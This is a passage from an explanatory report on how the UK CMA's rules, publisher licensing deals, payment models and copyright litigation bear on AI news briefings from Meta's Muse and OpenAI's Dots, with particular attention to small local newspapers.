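The rules don't apply to Muse or Dots, and they may not apply to Gemini, Google's closest equivalent. The Media Leader's *Google designated with ‘strategic market status’ by UK Competition and Markets Authority* reports that the designation includes AI Overviews and AI Mode but excludes the Gemini assistant. A newspaper could keep a story out of AI Overviews and still have no right under these rules to keep it out of a Gemini briefing. The CMA has said it will keep the exclusion under review. If it later designates Meta only for social media, Muse could fall outside the rules in the same way.

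### The separate changes to Muse's consumer terms

Meta also changed the terms that people accept when they sign up for Muse in the UK. That change concerned consumer protection, and newspapers are not a party to the contract. It is separate from the publishers' dispute, though the two are easy to confuse because both involved Meta's terms and the CMA in the same few weeks.

On the day Muse launched in the UK, the CMA (2026) said it had spent several weeks discussing the product with Meta, which then changed the terms "to make them fairer for consumers". It did not say which clauses changed. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) confirms that the regulator published no comparison of the old and new terms and gave Muse no formal approval. The word "required" in that headline is too strong, since the CMA doesn't claim to have ordered the changes.

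One likely candidate is the rule that makes users responsible for what Muse does. The CMA wrote that an assistant's terms should not surprise people about "where responsibility lies if something goes wrong", and that its talks with Meta covered consumers' statutory rights. This is only a guess, but comparing the UK terms from before and after the talks would show whether it is right.

The CMA is still talking to Meta and has set up a form for reporting problems with Muse and other assistants. It also expects companies to describe their assistants accurately. If Meta advertised Muse's briefings as reliable and they often contained serious errors, the CMA might be able to act on behalf of Muse's users, but newspapers whose stories Muse got wrong would have to seek a remedy elsewhere.

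## Do Meta and OpenAI pay for the journalism they use?

Both companies pay some publishers, mostly large ones. If press reports are right, News Corp, which owns the Times, the Sun and the Wall Street Journal, could receive about $100 million a year from the two combined. The independent local paper that broke the hospital story probably gets nothing from either. The contracts are private, and published descriptions of them don't seem to mention Muse, Dots or scheduled briefings.

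### The main deals

A licensing deal can let an AI company train its models on a publisher's articles, use the articles in answers, or both. Most of the details below come from Press Gazette's list of AI deals and lawsuits, as it stood in May 2026. OpenAI announced the Figaro deal on 18 November. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported the most recent Meta deal, which Condé Nast's departing chief executive had disclosed at a staff meeting. A dash means no price has been reported.

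| Date | Deal | Reported price | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI and the Associated Press | – | Training on the archive back to 1985 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI and Axel Springer | – | Summaries with links, including of paywalled articles; training |
| May 2024 | OpenAI and News Corp | More than $250m over five years | Display in answers; improving OpenAI's products |
| October 2024 | Meta and Reuters | – | Summaries and links in Meta AI, at first only in the US |
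| February 2025 | OpenAI and the Guardian | – | Short summaries and extracts, with credit |
| April 2025 | OpenAI and the Washington Post | – | Summaries, quotations and links in ChatGPT search |
| December 2025 | Meta and CNN, Fox News, Le Monde, People Inc., USA Today and others | – | Current news in Meta AI, with links |
| March 2026 | Meta and News Corp | Up to $50m a year for at least three years | Archive and new articles from US and UK titles |
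| November 2026 | OpenAI and Le Figaro | – | Summaries and excerpts, with links |
| November 2026 (reported) | Meta and Condé Nast | – | Not public |

News Corp's prices are unusually high. In 2024, OpenAI was reportedly offering publishers between $1 million and $5 million a year. Future, a British magazine company, said its OpenAI deal was "not financially material". People Inc. earned $52.7 million from "licensing and other" in the third quarter of 2026. It named Meta as a significant contributor, but it also named Apple News, so Meta's share is unknown.

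Accounts of Meta's December 2025 deals differ slightly. Press Gazette describes them as a way to bring current news into Meta AI, while Davies writes that Meta wanted the articles for Llama, its language model. The contracts may allow both, but a newspaper would want to know which uses its contract covers. A company that has trained a model on an archive may see little reason to pay for that archive again, but it needs new articles every morning to produce a briefing.

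*The future of news*, a 2024 report by a UK House of Lords committee, raised the same concern about whether these deals were one-time offers or lasting partnerships. At least one has since been renewed. OpenAI and Future extended their 2024 agreement on 3 December 2026, according to *OpenAI and Future renew strategic partnership on specialist content* (2026).

### Do the deals cover a briefing?

Whether OpenAI pays for the journalism Dots uses may depend on the wording of its deals with publishers. According to OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), the company may display News Corp's journalism "in response to user questions and to enhance its products". The phrase "to enhance its products" looks broad enough to include Dots. The Washington Post's deal covers ChatGPT search queries, and the Post could argue that an automatic message at 7:30 isn't a response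 to a query. OpenAI could reply that the user asked for the news when setting up the briefing.

Davies links Meta's deals to Muse's expansion, because users in each new country ask about local news, sport and politics, but she reports no contract term that mentions Muse. People Inc.'s Jon Roberts calls its Meta contract a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal". Taken literally, this would let Meta use People Inc.'s articles in Muse at no extra cost. The Condé Nast deal may have as much to do with shopping as with news. David Buttle, a publishing consultant, thinks good product journalism could support Meta's shopping features. If so, some reviewers would get paid for the kind of work that Muse used in Pachal's vacuum test.

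Other companies have been more specific. In October 2024, Microsoft introduced Copilot Daily, a spoken summary of news and weather, and promised to use only authorised sources, such as Reuters and the Financial Times. Perplexity has a $42.5 million fund for publishers, and the Columbia Journalism Review reports that payments depend partly on how often the AI agent in Perplexity's Comet browser uses their work to complete tasks. Axios is preparing feeds specifically for AI models and agents (Peterson, 2026, *Axios preps new Axios Direct feeds for AI models, agents*). Meta and OpenAI could therefore cover briefings in their contracts with publishers, and may already have done so privately.

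### Who bears the risk when use grows

Under a fixed fee, the AI company pays the same amount however often it uses the articles. People Inc.'s deal with Meta seems to work this way. Under a fee per use, it pays more the more it uses them. Reach, which publishes the Mirror, the Express and many regional papers, has such a contract with Amazon, and Meta pays Reuters when its chatbot uses Reuters' work. Under a revenue share, the publisher gets part of what the AI company earns. ProRata, a start-up with its own AI search engine, gives publishers half the revenue from answers that use their work.

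The invented newspaper from earlier can illustrate the difference. It loses £1,160 a month when its stories appear in 100,000 briefings, after counting the income from people who tap a link. Suppose each type of contract pays £1,160 at that level. Then suppose the number of briefings rises tenfold, but the AI company's revenue from them only triples because most of the new users don't pay. If briefings replace visits at the same rate, the newspaper's loss also rises tenfold, to £11,600.

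| Contract (illustrative) | Payment for 100,000 briefings | Payment for 1 million briefings | Newspaper's result at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed monthly fee | £1,160 | £1,160 | Loses £10,440 |
| 1.16p per briefing | £1,160 | £11,600 | Breaks even |
| Half of the revenue | £1,160 | £3,480 | Loses £8,120 |

Under a fixed fee, the newspaper's losses would rise if more briefings went out, while its payment would stay the same until it could renegotiate. But if only 20,000 went out, it would still collect £1,160 and lose £232. A small paper with a reporter's salary to pay might sensibly prefer a guaranteed income.

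A fee per use makes the AI company bear the risk that use will grow, and it might respond by choosing cheaper sources. A revenue share depends on how much the product earns. That could work badly for Muse's publishers, because a news briefing earns no commission. It would suit them better if the contract also counted commission from what the user buys afterwards, such as groceries.

### Only the AI company can count the uses

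The newspaper can't tell from its server log how many briefings used a story, so it has to rely on the AI company's count. The two sides also have to agree on what counts as a use. An assistant might open five reports on the hospital, base its summary on two and name one. Depending on the contract, the AI company could owe money to five publishers, two or one. ProRata divides the credit with a proprietary algorithm, so its publishers have to trust the algorithm as well as the count.

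Piers North, Reach's chief executive, told staff that the Amazon deal would bring more control over how Amazon uses Reach's work and, "crucially, more visibility". A fee per use could therefore address part of Press Gazette's complaint about visibility, as well as its complaint about money. But a publisher that receives only a total can't check it. A contract could let an independent auditor inspect the AI company's records, much as auditors have long checked newspaper sales for advertisers.

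### How Google pays

Google has mostly avoided the large lump sums that OpenAI has paid. *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (Brooker, 2026) covers a policy paper on AI that Google published in June 2026. The headline slightly overstates Google's position. Google said it was exploring "value-exchange models" and working with websites that help keep its AI answers fresh and accurate. It also maintained that training on public web pages should remain legal, and that sites should use robots.txt to refuse.

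Under one of its programmes, Google pays publishers when it judges that their work has contributed "significantly" to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, report that participants see a monthly sum but no explanation of how Google calculated it. Critics told them the scheme was closer to a legal fig leaf than a meaningful payout. It does cover Gemini, however, which the CMA's rules on Google leave out. The scheme has appealed more to small and medium-sized publishers than to large ones. Neither Meta nor OpenAI seems to have announced anything similar.

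Google's separate news AI pilot began in December 2025 with publishers including the Guardian, Der Spiegel and the Washington Post. Press Gazette understands that Google pays them in cash, but doesn't count the agreements as licences. Google has used the pilot to test audio briefings and promised clear attribution and links to the articles. Reach joined in October 2026. According to *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), Google will pay for "enhanced content rights", but neither company disclosed the price, the length of the deal or which AI features might use Reach's stories.

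North said that Reach was "pleased to work with those companies who recognise this value", which OpenAI could easily read as a message. In March, he had accused unnamed AI companies of stealing Reach's work, and Press Gazette understood that Reach was considering legal action against OpenAI. Tobitt (2026) quotes North's name for this strategy in the title of the article, *Reach CEO Piers North says AI approach ‘mixture of courtship and courts’*. The deals with Google and Amazon strengthen the strategy because Reach can show that other technology companies will pay for the same articles.

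### Three kinds of copying

Without a deal, what an AI company owes a publisher depends largely on copyright law. In the United States, the main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts consider four factors, including whether the copying is transformative (roughly, whether it serves a new purpose) and whether it harms the market for the original. A news briefing can involve copying when the model is trained, when the assistant fetches the news, and when it writes the summary, and a court could rule differently on each.

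OpenAI argues that training is fair use. Trade groups, librarians, law professors and others have filed briefs supporting it (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). One trade group argues that developers analyse articles during training and don't copy them for anyone to read. The US government has also told the court that training shouldn't expose developers to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The publishers reply that OpenAI's and Microsoft's own experts admit the companies' models didn't need news articles to learn to generalise (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026).

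The copying at 7:30 matters more for Muse and Dots. Engineers call writing answers from fetched articles retrieval-augmented generation. The publishers argue that it serves the same purpose as the original articles, delivering news to readers. That argument seems stronger than the one about training, because a briefing does much the same job as a newspaper.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side in the case but makes a similar distinction. It told the court that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. Even if the judge agreed, a three-sentence briefing item might reproduce very little of the article.

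When CNN sued it in May 2026, Perplexity replied, "You can't copyright facts." That is correct, but a summary can also borrow an article's phrases and structure. In a case against the Canadian AI company Cohere, publishers object to what they call "substitutional summaries", which replace the original article for the reader. That argument is stronger when the summary is longer and closer to the article, so it probably works less well against a short briefing item than against a long answer to a follow-up question.

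### Rulings and pending claims

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and at the start of November 2026 the judge had not ruled on fair use. Both companies have asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The Times and other news plaintiffs opposed this in a brief on 23 October. OpenAI's account of the case lists some smaller rulings, including two orders that narrowed the claims.

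The table gives the position in the other cases as of May 2026.

| Case | What the claim covers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times and others v. OpenAI and Microsoft (US) | Training; fetching articles for answers | No ruling on fair use |
| News publishers v. Cohere (US) | Training; fetching; summaries | Publishers won the first round; the case continues |
| New York Times, Chicago Tribune and CNN v. Perplexity (US, three cases) | Mainly the use of articles in answers | Pending |
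| Yomiuri Shimbun v. Perplexity (Japan) | Alleged copying of 119,467 articles for answers | Pending |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI (UK) | Images; Getty dropped its claim about training | High Court ruled largely for Stability AI in November 2025 |

The publishers won the first round against Cohere, which lets their case continue but doesn't establish that Cohere broke the law. Press Gazette lists no case by a news publisher against Meta.

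The news plaintiffs in New York assert rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. Nine regional papers that sued in November 2025 are together seeking more than $10 billion. The case could affect licence fees before it ends. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, report that newly unsealed material in the Times case could help publishers in licensing talks.

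OpenAI could win on training but lose on fetching. It would then owe nothing for the old articles used to train its models, but it would need permission to use a new article in an answer, at least if the answer copied enough of the article. That would give publishers considerable leverage over briefings. If OpenAI won on both, publishers would have to rely mainly on technical blocks and contracts, and licence fees would probably fall.

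### Copyright policy in the UK

British law has no fair-use rule as broad as the American one. The Lords committee explained in 2024 that a company needs a licence to copy articles for AI training unless a specific exception applies, such as the one for non-commercial research. AI companies argued that existing exceptions covered them, and publishers disagreed. The Getty case could have tested the law, but Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial.

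At the time, ministers were reportedly considering an opt-out, which would let AI companies copy any work whose owner hadn't refused. The committee advised against it. The Financial Times had told the committee that publishers would have no clear way to enforce a refusal except through uncertain court cases that few can afford. Parliament doesn't seem to have changed the rule since.

An opt-out for training wouldn't necessarily settle whether a publisher's news could be used in briefings. The committee asked for any new rules to make clear how far they protect news that an AI tool uses in real time, as well as archives used for training. Real-time use may matter more for Muse and Dots, and a law that dealt only with training would leave it to the courts.

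### Who gets left out

Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025) found that several dozen publishers had agreements with OpenAI or Perplexity, while most news organisations were "watching from the sidelines". The Reuters Institute reports that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. The United States and the UK are exceptions, with several partners each, and so is France, now that Le Figaro has joined Le Monde. But OpenAI's general preference for large publishers is clear enough. A contract with a four-person weekly also takes lawyers' time but gives the company far fewer articles.

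Whether a local paper is paid depends largely on who owns it. Meta's deal with USA Today includes the company's regional titles, and OpenAI's deal with Hearst covers 40 American newspapers. An independent paper has no large owner to negotiate for it, even if it covers its town better. In the UK, Meta's known deals cover News Corp's national titles and the Reuters agency, but no local publisher.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Axios also paid for local reporting, by funding newsrooms in four American cities. That adds reporters, but it doesn't compensate the papers already there, and it gives them a new competitor.

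Small publishers would have a better chance of being paid if they sold their work together. The News/Media Alliance has negotiated licences with the AI companies ProRata and Bria, and its members can choose to join them. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Yahoo became the first company to take a licence from the Internet Licensing Collective, which offers publishers payment for work used in AI search. Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* reports that Apple has approached more than 20 news organisations, some of them local, about using their journalism in Siri.

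These schemes pay only for use by the companies that join them. If the hospital paper signed up to a collective licence, it might earn something when Yahoo used its story, but it would get nothing from a Muse or Dots briefing until Meta or OpenAI took a licence too.
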